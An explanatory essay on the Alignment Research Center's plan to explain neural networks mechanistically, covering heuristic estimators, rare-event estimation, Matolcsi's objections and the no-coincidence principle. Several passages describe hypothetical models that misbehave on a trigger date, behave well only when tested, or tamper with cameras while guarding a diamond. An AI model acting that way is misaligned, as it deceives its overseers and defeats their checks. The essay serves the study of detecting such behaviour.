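# Explaining everything a neural network does: the obstacles, and whether it can be done

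## What it would mean to explain everything a network does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers start with random values for these constants and let an automatic procedure change them until the function does something useful, such as continuing a text or playing chess. The procedure doesn't produce an explanation of how the finished network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find one.

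A few researchers hope to automate that work completely, with a single procedure that would take a trained network and explain everything about it that has an explanation. The most developed plan of this kind comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano that works on formal, mechanistic explanations of network behaviour. ARC's explanations would be mathematical objects for a computer to use, and people might not understand them at all.

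### Networks, training and testing

The simplest standard design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An input enters as a list of numbers x. The network multiplies the list by a table of constants W₁, applies a fixed function φ to every entry of the result, multiplies by a second table W₂, and carries on in this way to the output. With two intermediate layers the whole network is

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

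and Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, uses the same formula for any number of layers. A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The constants in the tables are the weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are the activations, and they change with every input. Language models have a more elaborate layout and up to trillions of weights, but they too consist of weights, activations and simple fixed functions.

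To train a network, engineers pick a training loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough of these steps the loss is low, but engineers can carry out the whole process without knowing why it is low.

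So people learn what a network does mostly by sampling, which means running it on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is hard to improve on for common behaviour, because ten thousand runs are enough to estimate a frequency to within about one percentage point, however large the network is. Rare behaviour takes many more runs to measure, since an event with probability p occurs only about once every 1/p runs. A tester who sees no failures in a million runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly three in a million. At that rate, a system that handled a billion requests a day would fail about three thousand times daily.

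The inputs may also change after the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on inputs from today's traffic would almost never trigger the bad behaviour, but in 2032 it would no longer be rare.

### An explanation that nobody has to read

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network by looking inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it produces. These explanations concern the model itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes through its mechanism and could turn out to be false. In practice, a researcher looks for parts of the network that a person can name, such as a pattern of activations that goes with a certain concept. The researcher then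 works out how those parts combine to produce an output, though the resulting explanation is nearly always partial.

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic historically aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help safety within months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

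The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still aims for a complete explanation, but doesn't require that people be able to understand it. *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts the "partial, human understanding" that most of the field pursues with ARC's goal of "full, algorithmic understanding". "Partial" is a little unfair as a description of everyone else, given what Anthropic's team used to aim for. The difference that holds up is that ARC's explanations are meant to be used by an algorithm. An explanation, written π, may be as large and as opaque as the network. The algorithm, called the estimator and written G, takes the network and π and estimates some quantity, such as how often the network gives a certain kind of output. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the most ambitious interpretability work, the kind meant to be solid enough to train a model against, as quite close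 to ARC's.

Suppose a network plays chess. Every question to the estimator has to be a request for a number, such as the probability that the network wins from some position. The estimator would return a lower probability in games where the network plays to lose, because the explanation has to include whatever machinery normally makes the network win. It would never print the sentence "this network is not trying to win".

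ARC also restricts the meaning of "everything". It wants π to capture all of a network's structure, meaning whatever makes it differ from a typical network with random weights. ARC treats the remaining detail, which is endless and follows no pattern, as random. If a question depends on such detail, G has to spend computing time on it.

### The presumption of independence

An estimator like this needs a way of reasoning that is weaker than proof, because proofs about large networks are out of reach, but that involves more than running the network and counting the results. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) models this reasoning on the informal arguments mathematicians use to guess whether a conjecture is true.

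Their main example concerns twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. How often are x and x + 2 both prime? Nobody can calculate this directly. But someone who knows of no connection between the two events can provisionally multiply the probabilities, get 1/(ln N)², and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. That number grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many pairs. The rule behind the multiplication is the presumption of independence: until someone points out a relation between X and Y, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages,

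E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

The same argument applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, which is completely wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Estimates of this kind are therefore always open to revision. For twin primes, the known corrections are mild. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime, and all known effects together raise the estimate by about 30%. A probability produced by this method accounts for bad luck but not for the chance that everyone has overlooked a relation.

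The same reasoning applies to computations, which is why it matters for networks. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function that turns an input into 256 bits, and one can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. If the inputs to each internal operation are treated as independent, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. With 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This estimate comes from the circuit's wiring, without running the circuit.

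Christiano and colleagues then asked what program could do this in general. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns true, false or undecided. A heuristic estimator, as they call it, takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, even when the set is empty. It takes a set because one argument may give a reason for a higher value and another a reason for a lower one, and the estimator has to combine them. They listed six properties a sensible estimator should have, including that its guesses add up the way averages do, be consistent with proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence by default. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because if two effects in a network cancel, an argument that reveals only one of them moves the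 estimate away from the truth.

By 2025 ARC's notation had become G(θ, π, ε), where θ is the weights and ε is the acceptable error. G is allowed more running time when ε is smaller. In the simplest versions for a neural network, G summarizes one layer's activations with a few statistics, such as averages and correlations, then uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer.

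### Deducing an answer and extrapolating to one

Sampling is inductive. Someone who samples assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, and infers from a steady result that there must be a reason for it, without finding the reason. Mechanistic estimation is deductive, and derives the result from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by the ARC researcher Mike Winer, gives the working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule applies to every part of the network as much as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, G may not extrapolate that pattern to other inputs. Two examples from *Competing with sampling* show the rule's benefits and drawbacks.

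In the first, a separate program called a catastrophe detector reads each output of a network and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average of the detector's answers is then the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, that each holds with probability one in a million, and that an analysis of the network and its inputs has shown the three to be independent. The probability of catastrophe is

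10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Seeing one case just by running the network and watching the detector would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure needs only about three million, because they can measure each of the three conditions separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

Three million runs give only a rough estimate, because a one-in-a-million event turns up about once in a million runs. Getting each factor to within 10% would take about a hundred times as many runs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸. The assumption that the three conditions are independent is a bigger problem. If a hidden mechanism switches them all on together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and measuring each condition separately would not reveal this. A network that misbehaves on a cue would contain such a mechanism, so the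 accuracy of the estimate depends on whether π records it. The example is also only partly deductive, because the probabilities of the three conditions still come from sampling. ARC would like to replace those with structural estimates too.

In the second example, a network takes n bits and returns a number. The only explanation available is a crude argument that the average output should be 0. G runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1, but G's estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because each of the 100 checked inputs adds 1 to the total over all 2ⁿ inputs and every unchecked input keeps its default value of 0. With n = 100, G's estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

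For most programs that anyone has written, the sampling estimate is the better one, as most people would expect, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) deliberately accepts G's odd answer. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and G would also return 1 if given that explanation. Without it, G has no basis for estimating the outputs on the other inputs. ARC insists on this because a network could behave well on every input a tester tries and differently elsewhere. But this policy makes G's estimates depend entirely on the explanation π. With a poor explanation, G is far worse than plain testing, so ARC has to produce a good one every time.

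An estimate that stays close to its default can also be more accurate than sampling. Winer takes the function that equals +1 when a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 when the count is odd, and asks for its average over the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion. Averaging the values at 10,000 random numbers gives an error of about 0.01. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, on the presumption that the values behave like unrelated coin flips, and each checked number shifts the total only by its own share. If the presumption is right, the true average lies within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is about three hundred times closer to it than the sample average. The estimator still counts as mechanistic when it chooses the numbers at random, because the rule forbids only extending their average to the rest.

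### What the explanations are for

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. After he left, he published a series describing ARC's plan in detail and giving his reasons for doubting it. ARC refers its own readers to the series. As he describes it, ARC first designs a loss function that measures how good an explanation is. While gradient descent trains the network, an automatic search adjusts the explanation to lower this loss. If all goes well, training ends with a network and an explanation of everything in it that can be explained.

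The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has two main uses in mind. Low probability estimation is calculating how often a network would do something disastrous when the event is too rare to show up in tests. Mechanistic anomaly detection is noticing that a good-looking output came about for an unusual reason. For example, a system that guards a diamond might produce reassuring camera pictures because the diamond is safe, or because it has tampered with the cameras. ARC's *Research update* (2024) adds a third possible use, safe distillation. By June 2026, Winer put estimating catastrophic behaviour at the centre of the plan, followed by training the network to lower that estimate. He called anomaly detection optional and mostly set aside for now, and wrote that nobody had managed to turn the hope behind it into a well-defined conjecture.

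The emphasis had shifted before. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) traces the programme back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has registered about the world even when a false report would look better. Formal explanations became the favoured route in late 2022, with the work on the presumption of independence and the first posts on anomaly detection. In 2024 ARC proposed a way to score explanations and ran experiments on rare outputs of small language models. In those experiments, a method in the spirit of the programme did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that search directly for inputs that trigger the rare output. ARC had no fixed standard for a good enough estimate until 2025, when it adopted the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a mechanistic estimator should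 be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. The first full result on neural networks followed in May 2026 and covers networks with random weights, a case Hilton likens to the base case of a proof by induction.

This history affects how to read Matolcsi's posts, because he left ARC before it began using sampling as a benchmark. Winer says that much of what ARC now considers central appears in neither those posts nor ARC's 2024 overview.

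### The odds people give

Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, and reports that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. He writes that, given the stakes, adopting any higher figure out of fear of overconfidence would have obliged him to keep working on the project, so he went with his own view of the problem. Most of his objections are that the goal is far off, not that it is impossible. He compares the effort to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. He does expect that the work might produce some useful technique.

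Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. For him, success means automatically and efficiently finding explanations of networks trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He divides the risk between two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was in the first place.

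Matolcsi and Christiano both expect the full plan to fail, so their forecasts are closer than their quarrel suggests. Neither man is neutral, since Matolcsi left because he had become pessimistic, and the people who stayed or came back had not. Christiano also makes a checkable prediction that, if the programme fails, there is a significant probability ARC will find this out within 6 to 12 months.

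### The steps of the task

For the plan to work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first has to settle which facts about a network need an explanation. For example, a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact from its training text, and its weights contain no deeper reason for that fact. For the behaviour that does need explaining, reasonably short explanations have to exist. ARC conjectures that they do, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC then needs a score that tells good explanations from bad ones, and a way to direct limited effort towards behaviour that could be dangerous. It listed all of these as open subproblems in 2024. The search for explanations also has to keep pace with training, or no developer could afford it. Finally, the method has to work on actual networks. ARC has started with random weights and with trained networks of between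 10 and 432 parameters, while the language models that prompted the work have up to trillions.

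## Separating behaviour that needs explaining from facts of the data

Matolcsi calls a fact that a network has simply picked up from its data, with no further explanation inside the network, an empirical regularity. In Matolcsi's version of the example, the network is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". This fact has causes in the outside world. A man of that name won an election in 2008, partly because of the state of the economy, which was partly due to the previous government, and the chain of causes goes back further still. None of this history is inside GPT-2, so an automatic search for explanations should accept the fact without trying to explain it further.

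Behaviour that needs explaining might also get classed as a fact of the data. Suppose a model behaves well in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. Someone could call this a fact of the data, since the training text contains many polite requests with helpful answers and the model reproduces the pattern. But a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would get the same test results. ARC wants explanations in order to tell these two models apart, and an explanation that accepts the good behaviour as a brute fact adds nothing to the test results.

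Matolcsi thought the project was most likely to fail at this point. While he worked at ARC, he noticed that the team kept postponing its hardest questions until after it had dealt with empirical regularities, but it didn't really know how to deal with those either.

### Why there is no obvious line

It is hard to accept simple facts and explain only complicated ones, because even simple facts can have a deeper explanation. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and that uses both facts but has no theory connecting them. Each fact looks simple enough to accept, yet both follow from gravity, and most people would prefer an explanation that derived them from it. A search rewarded for such derivations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never had, and nothing limits how much more compute that might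 take than training the model did. Having a deeper cause therefore can't be the test for what needs explaining, because almost everything has one.

Explaining only the model's reasoning and leaving out its picture of the world doesn't help much, because the two may not be separable. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes the structure of networks, predicts that learned programs will often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". In such a mixture, a rule of thumb about chess openings is both a belief about chess and a step in choosing a move. Sometimes the picture of the world is also the part that matters. For example, estimating how often a model would join a coup requires knowing how likely the signal for the coup is to appear, and the model's own expectations about its future inputs are relevant to that. A model's reasoning may also contain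 many oddities that the model can't explain, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology.

Because of these difficulties, ARC moved towards explaining only what the AI knows. Matolcsi doubted that this made sense as a definition. One of ARC's test networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a short list, and it is hard to say what that network "understands".

A defender of the plan pointed out that training already handles the same problem without anyone specifying which facts to take as given. Gradient descent stores "Obama follows Barack" as a separate fact, but it doesn't need separate facts for falling apples and falling pears. It finds a workable mixture of memory and general rules because that lowers the loss. A score for explanations that paralleled the training loss might then take the same facts as given. It would not take deliberate deception as given,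 since a model has to reason its way to deception.

The analogy with training is imperfect because training only has to produce a model that performs well. An explanation would have to identify scheming even where it contributes nothing to performance, while ignoring countless other details that also contribute nothing. The success of training is therefore weak evidence that any method could find such an explanation.

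Another ARC researcher at first hoped to build a theory of explanations that worked on networks in general and deal with real data later. After some discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model that raises real safety problems will have learned from real data. The researcher still thought it would be easier to work out explanations first.

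### The value of a queen

In 2025 ARC expected to treat even some logical facts, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", as regularities without an explanation. But the value of a queen follows from the rules of chess. If a network's knowledge of that value could be treated this way, it would be hard to say why "the model tells the truth" could not be.

ARC has since dropped this idea. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. ARC now accepts unexplained facts only about inputs from an unknown distribution, such as text that people write. Christiano draws the same distinction in *Returning to ARC*, between "learning about the environment" and "testing computational machinery".

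Suppose that losing its queen makes a chess network 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent program (a hypothetical figure from ARC). The rules, the opponent and the network are fully specified, so the 96.2% is a mathematical fact, like the number of primes below a million. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator to estimate it more accurately than playing out many games would.

Before accounting for the network at all, the estimator would have to predict how often White wins from a given position when both sides move at random, which would itself take a good deal of work. It might do this by tracking a few features of the position through the game and then adding the interactions between them. ARC thinks the algorithm for this should be no more complicated than the rules of chess. To predict a match between two networks, the estimator would then need an explanation of each. According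 to the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a chess network avoids some of the trouble with unknown inputs, but its mechanism would be just as hard to explain as a language model's.

The new position also splits the Obama example into two facts. People who write "Barack" usually write "Obama" next, which is a fact about the data that ARC accepts without explanation. GPT-2 gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack", which is a fact about arithmetic on GPT-2's weights, so the estimator has to derive it from them. GPT-2's low loss on such sentences follows from the two facts together. The claim "the model behaves nicely when asked" splits in the same way. How often people ask, and in what words, is a fact about the data. What the model does when asked is a computation, and it needs explaining even if the model has behaved nicely in every test.

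This is a much better line than the ones Matolcsi was arguing against, because it sorts facts by where they come from rather than by how deep or complicated they seem. It also makes failure easier to see, since ARC can no longer blame empirical regularities for the parts of a chess network it can't explain. But the programme becomes more ambitious, as ARC admits, because the difficulty has moved to the earlier step of explaining computations at all.

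### Preferring simpler facts

Someone could still disguise a claim about the model as a claim about the data. Suppose they hypothesise that each input comes from the following process: draw an input at random, run the model M on it, and if M misbehaves, discard the input and draw again. Under this hypothesis M always behaves well, so nothing about M needs explaining. A sample can't refute the hypothesis if M behaved well on every input in it.

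ARC's answer is to prefer simpler facts. Naming one pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits, but the hypothesis about nature has to contain a description of M, which would take 16 trillion bits for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. No method that penalizes complexity, as Bayesian statistics and machine learning both do in effect, would select that hypothesis. ARC hopes instead for an enormous collection of small facts, corresponding very roughly to a subset of M's parameters, from which it can derive how well M performs.

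The argument works only if the hypothesis about the data must be stated without reference to M. The estimator G already receives M's weights as an input. If the hypothesis may refer to them, "inputs on which M behaves nicely" takes few more bits to state than a definition of "nicely", and the 16 trillion bits no longer count against it. ARC would therefore have to learn facts about the data without letting them refer to M. It plans to score those facts by how well they predict, which helps, but the predictions are to cover "various intermediate quantities" as well as raw data. If those quantities include M's activations, keeping the facts independent of M will take some care.

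The length of a fact doesn't by itself determine whether it needs explaining, as ARC's example of a random function shows. In this example, a network is trained on pairs (x, f(x)), where f is a function chosen at random. If x has 20 bits and f(x) has one, the complete table has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million bits, and nearly every f has no appreciably shorter description. The fact that y = f(x) is then tens of thousands of times longer than the fact about Obama, but ARC still accepts it as a brute fact because it has no simpler explanation.

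ARC isn't worried by this case, because a network that has memorized a table does no interesting internal work. A model can be dangerously misaligned only if it has machinery for things like planning, memory and inference, and behaviour that comes from such machinery is a nontrivial consequence of it. For those models, ARC thinks it can separate out a smaller hypothesis about the data. This view seems right for a pure table and for a pure planner, but most of a language model probably lies between the two.

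The example becomes harder if a cipher computes f from a secret 128-bit key. The outputs look random to anyone without the key, although a short program and the key would reproduce them all. A search that prefers simple facts would still accept each observed pair as a brute fact, because finding the key is practically impossible. This is harmless if the network has only memorized the pairs. But if someone has built the key into the network, its outputs will also be correct on new pairs, where the estimator predicts only chance accuracy. Testing on fresh data would reveal this error. Still, the example shows that "the simplest fact available" depends on who is searching, and that the search for explanations has to be about as good as whatever process put the structure into the network.

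With this distinction, the example of the apples and the Moon seems less of a problem. A theory of gravity would shorten the list of facts about the data, so a preference for simplicity does push the search towards one. ARC also wants to model roughly the same facts as the AI does, which pushes the other way. But if the search never finds gravity, the explanation contains two facts where one theory would have been enough, and the estimate of the model's behaviour is no worse. Deriving gravity would waste effort, but that is a milder problem than not knowing what to explain.

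### Sampling nature but not the model

Counting is the only way to learn how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework and how often for advice about a relationship. Winer reconciles this with the ban on extrapolating from samples by allowing ARC to sample nature but not the model. His reason is that gradient descent has strongly optimised the model's weights to make it look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in this way.

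His simplest example is a number x from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, of known width but unknown mean. The task is to estimate the average of f(x), where f is the network, from T samples of x. Ordinary sampling would average f over the samples. Winer's alternative uses them only to estimate the mean of the bell curve, and then calculates the average of f over that curve from the structure of f. For large T the squared errors are approximately

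ordinary sampling: Var(f(x)) / T

fitting the curve first: ρ² · Var(f(x)) / T

where Var is the variance and ρ is the correlation between f(x) and x. Both shrink in proportion to 1/T, but ρ² is never more than 1, so fitting the curve first is at least as accurate.

The gain can be large for rare events. Suppose the bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and f returns 1 when x is above 4 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is about 3.2 in 100,000. If we run f on 10,000 samples, about 73% of the time it will never return 1, and we will estimate zero. If we instead use those samples to fit the curve's mean and calculate the average from that, our estimate will typically be within about 4% of the true value.

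All of this depends on knowing that the distribution is a bell curve. If one input in a thousand came from a much wider curve, with standard deviation 5, the true average would be more than seven times the estimate, and fitting the mean would not reveal the error. Winer accepts that the method needs a prior assumption about the distribution's shape. He suggests richer ones, such as the output of a generative network with random weights, and says that ARC can often beat sampling with such an assumption. The inputs to a language model don't come with an assumption of this kind. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists real inputs, which researchers can sample but can't describe with a formula, among the key open challenges.

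The facts about nature also have to hold outside the sample. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC accepts that it will have to describe the real world with machine-learned hypotheses, and that these need to generalize well. So ARC still extrapolates about the data, but not when it analyses the model. The estimator could perfectly trace the mechanism of the model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, and still return a tiny probability of catastrophe if the hypothesis about inputs gave almost no weight to that date. The developer would have to think to ask separately about inputs from 2032.

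### When models write the data

The reason for trusting nature is good for rainfall but weaker for text, because language models now write some of the web pages, training examples and messages that other models read. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants examples to corrupt a model, but text from an optimized model can also get into the data without anyone planting it.

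How much this matters depends on which model wrote the text. When a new model learns from an older model's summaries, the older model's habits shape the data. But nothing has optimized the summaries to mislead an estimator of the new model, so sampling them is probably about as safe as sampling human prose. Sampling is riskier when an agent exchanges messages with copies of itself. If the copies all tend to misbehave on a certain cue, they might also send that cue, and they might send it only in circumstances that the sample of past messages doesn't cover. An estimate from the sample would then be that the cue hardly ever occurs.

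By Winer's reasoning, the copies count as part of the model, not part of nature. ARC would have to treat the whole exchange as one computation and explain all of it. This seems feasible in principle for copies of one model, since they share their weights and could share an explanation. If the messages come from another company's agent, the developer has neither that agent's weights nor a record of its training, and can only sample its outputs. The rule can still hold, but it covers less of what a deployed agent reads than the homework example suggests.

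### Replacing the world with a generator

A developer could try to avoid the unknown distribution altogether. Train a generative network g to imitate real inputs and feed it random Gaussian numbers z. Pass the results to the model M, and let a catastrophe detector C judge each output. The probability of catastrophe is then

Pr[ C(M(g(z))) = 1 ],

a purely mathematical quantity that makes no mention of the world. ARC had considered this, and a reader of Matolcsi's post asked why it wouldn't be enough.

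Matolcsi replied that this only moves the problem to the network g, which has to learn from real data. The regularity about Obama is now in g's weights, with no deeper reason there than it had before. A search for the best explanation of the whole formula could also go mostly into explaining why g produces the inputs it does, which M never had to learn. And the formula doesn't cover pretraining, where the loss on real text is what needs explaining. The reader answered that if explaining a network during its training adds only a small percentage to the work, the developer can do that extra work for g as well. They largely agreed that this leads back to the original problem, since some network in the chain has to learn from the world.

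ARC's 2026 position makes the proposal look somewhat better. ARC now hopes for an explanation of about a trillion parameters for a network of a trillion parameters, which could include the facts stored in g without explaining what caused them. But the formula still can't show that g resembles the world. If g almost never produces some input that real users will one day send, the estimate may be badly wrong for those users even if it is exactly right for the inputs g produces.

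### Calculators, search engines and people

Even a perfect account of the weights can't fully explain how well an agent does on a set of problems if it runs code, searches the web or talks to people, because its success also depends on whether the Python interpreter works and what the internet contains. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the team decided that the explanation only needed to include "as much as the model knows" about such things.

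He never understood how this fitted with ARC's other aims. An explanation limited to what the model believes seems to explain why the model expects to succeed, and it isn't clear that a model has any such expectation. ARC agreed that it wanted to explain the actual success rate, but that rate depends on the tools themselves, whatever the model believes about them.

The division between data and computation answers much of this. Imagine an agent that solves arithmetic problems with a calculator. It types the right expression for 90% of the problems, and the calculator returns the right answer 99.9% of the time. On the presumption that the two are independent, the success rate is

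0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.899.

The 90% is a fact about the agent that the estimator has to derive from the weights, while the 99.9% is a fact about the environment that ARC may learn by watching calculators. If the agent had a false belief about calculators, that could lower the 90% but not the 99.9%. Multiplying the two figures would give a wrong answer only if the calculator tended to fail on the expressions this agent types, and the explanation would then have to include that connection.

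ARC plans to represent facts about the environment in the same flexible form that machine learning uses, and to train that part of the explanation to make good predictions. This makes "as much as the model knows" more definite. ARC argues that if the explanation contains everything about the environment needed to predict the training loss, it should contain at least everything the model could have learned by lowering that loss. Winer says ARC wants the explanation to gain every new fact that the model learns. For example, if a model has learned that certain chemicals would improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer, the estimated risk of catastrophe should rise when the model proposes to use them, even if no human knows about the danger.

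The argument covers what a model learns in training, but an agent can also read a new fact on a web page and act on it an hour later. The estimator would have to account for what the agent does with such a page, and the hypothesis about inputs would have to include the page as a realistic possibility. ARC has spent less time on outside tools than on explaining computations. It expects that if the programme fails, it will probably fail even where the environment is fully specified, as with a Python interpreter.

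### Explanations that run through goals

People are part of the environment too, and the shortest way to predict what they will do is often to consider what they want. Matolcsi expects to find food on a shop's shelves in the morning because the shop has fairly competent employees whose job is to put it there. He can predict this without knowing where they buy the food or how they transport it. He calls this a teleological explanation, meaning one that relies on an agent's goal, and thinks any concise account of a world full of agents must include such steps.

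The same kind of step would ruin an explanation of the AI that guards a diamond. "Its goal is to make the cameras show a diamond, and it is very competent, so the cameras will show a diamond" is short and probably true, but it applies equally to an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi could not find out how much of an explanation ARC would allow to take this form.

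The 2026 position implies that an explanation may use the reliability of the shop's employees as an observed fact, because they belong to the environment. It also implies that an explanation can't treat the guard's reliability this way, because the guard is the network under study. ARC doesn't let an explanation simply assert that a network is good at its task. The explanation has to trace which activations vary together and why that leads to the output.

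The guard might instead design a second AI to do the job, or hire people. If an explanation relies on the helper's goal, we again can't use it to tell whether the helper is protecting the diamond or the picture. Sampling is also risky, because the guard chose and instructed the helper, so the helper's behaviour isn't independent of the guard's aims. ARC agrees with Matolcsi about this and accepts the limitation. The guard would itself be uncertain whether its new AI was aligned, and ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the systems it builds. ARC would offer its methods to AIs doing research, just as it does to human researchers.

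Even if the guard works alone, there is another problem: the estimator can calculate what the cameras will probably show, but the owner cares about the diamond. One remedy, from the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, is to use the estimator to calculate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That probability should jump when the guard starts tampering, unless the guard can fool the investigators as well. To handle that case, ARC would need a way to refer to the diamond itself, as whatever property of the world causes certain regularities in what people observe. ARC has some ideas about how to do this but describes them as far from complete, and it plans to explain computations and directly observable events first.

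## Whether every surprising behaviour has a short explanation

ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, which is possible only if those explanations exist. Its reason for thinking they do comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe statements they can't prove. For example, almost everyone believes that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, that would be an outrageous coincidence, and nothing about π suggests a cause. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

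ARC's version also says that the reason, written in the right formal language, should not be much longer than the statement it explains. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025), the ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote that the coincidence ARC cares about most is that a trained network has a far lower loss than a network with random weights. If some networks behave well for no reason that anyone could write down, no search will find an explanation π for them, and the estimator G will have only its defaults to use. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's whole agenda.

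### The twin primes in numbers

The twin primes are the standard example of a short argument for something nobody can prove. The argument's accuracy can be checked on pairs below a billion. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent events, summing 1/(ln n)² over that range gives 2.59 million pairs.

Small primes make the two events dependent. For each small prime p, we can compare how often p really divides neither x nor x + 2 with how often independence predicts this:

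p = 2: (1/2) / (1/4) = 2

p = 3: (1/3) / (4/9) = 0.75

p = 5: (3/5) / (16/25) ≈ 0.94

p = 7: (5/7) / (36/49) ≈ 0.97

The factor for 2 is large because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. The other factors are below 1 because x has to avoid two remainders instead of one. The product of the factors over all primes is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 3,425,308 pairs. The true count is 3,424,506, so the estimate is too high by about 0.02%. The same correction reduces the estimate for x and x + 1 to zero, because the factor for 2 is zero in that case.

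Proving the twin prime conjecture is much harder than making the heuristic argument for it. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and other mathematicians soon reduced this to 246. That record stood for about twelve years. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) reports that Julia Stadlmann of Oxford lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026, Axiom's AI system reached 212 on 3 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 186 a few hours later. None of these proofs reached the gap of 2 that the conjecture requires. They are consistent with the heuristic argument, which predicts infinitely many pairs at every even gap, but they don't make it more precise.

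### Estimates that failed for a reason

The principle matters most where the default estimate is wrong. Christiano and colleagues work through the example of the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive whole numbers. Treating the two sides as unrelated, they expect the number of solutions to be roughly proportional to the sum of 1/aⁿ⁻² over all a. This gives only a 2.8% chance that any solution exists for n = 4, and 0.005% for all n from 6 upwards combined. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that there are none, a result known as Fermat's last theorem.

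For n = 3, however, the sum grows without limit, so the estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three among the numbers up to a million. There are none. The estimate fails because solutions of different sizes are not independent. A formula turns any solution in cubes into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there can't be any large ones. Mathematicians knew this centuries before they could prove the full theorem.

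It would be wrong to conclude that such estimates fail whenever they predict a few rare solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and the smallest solution is

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

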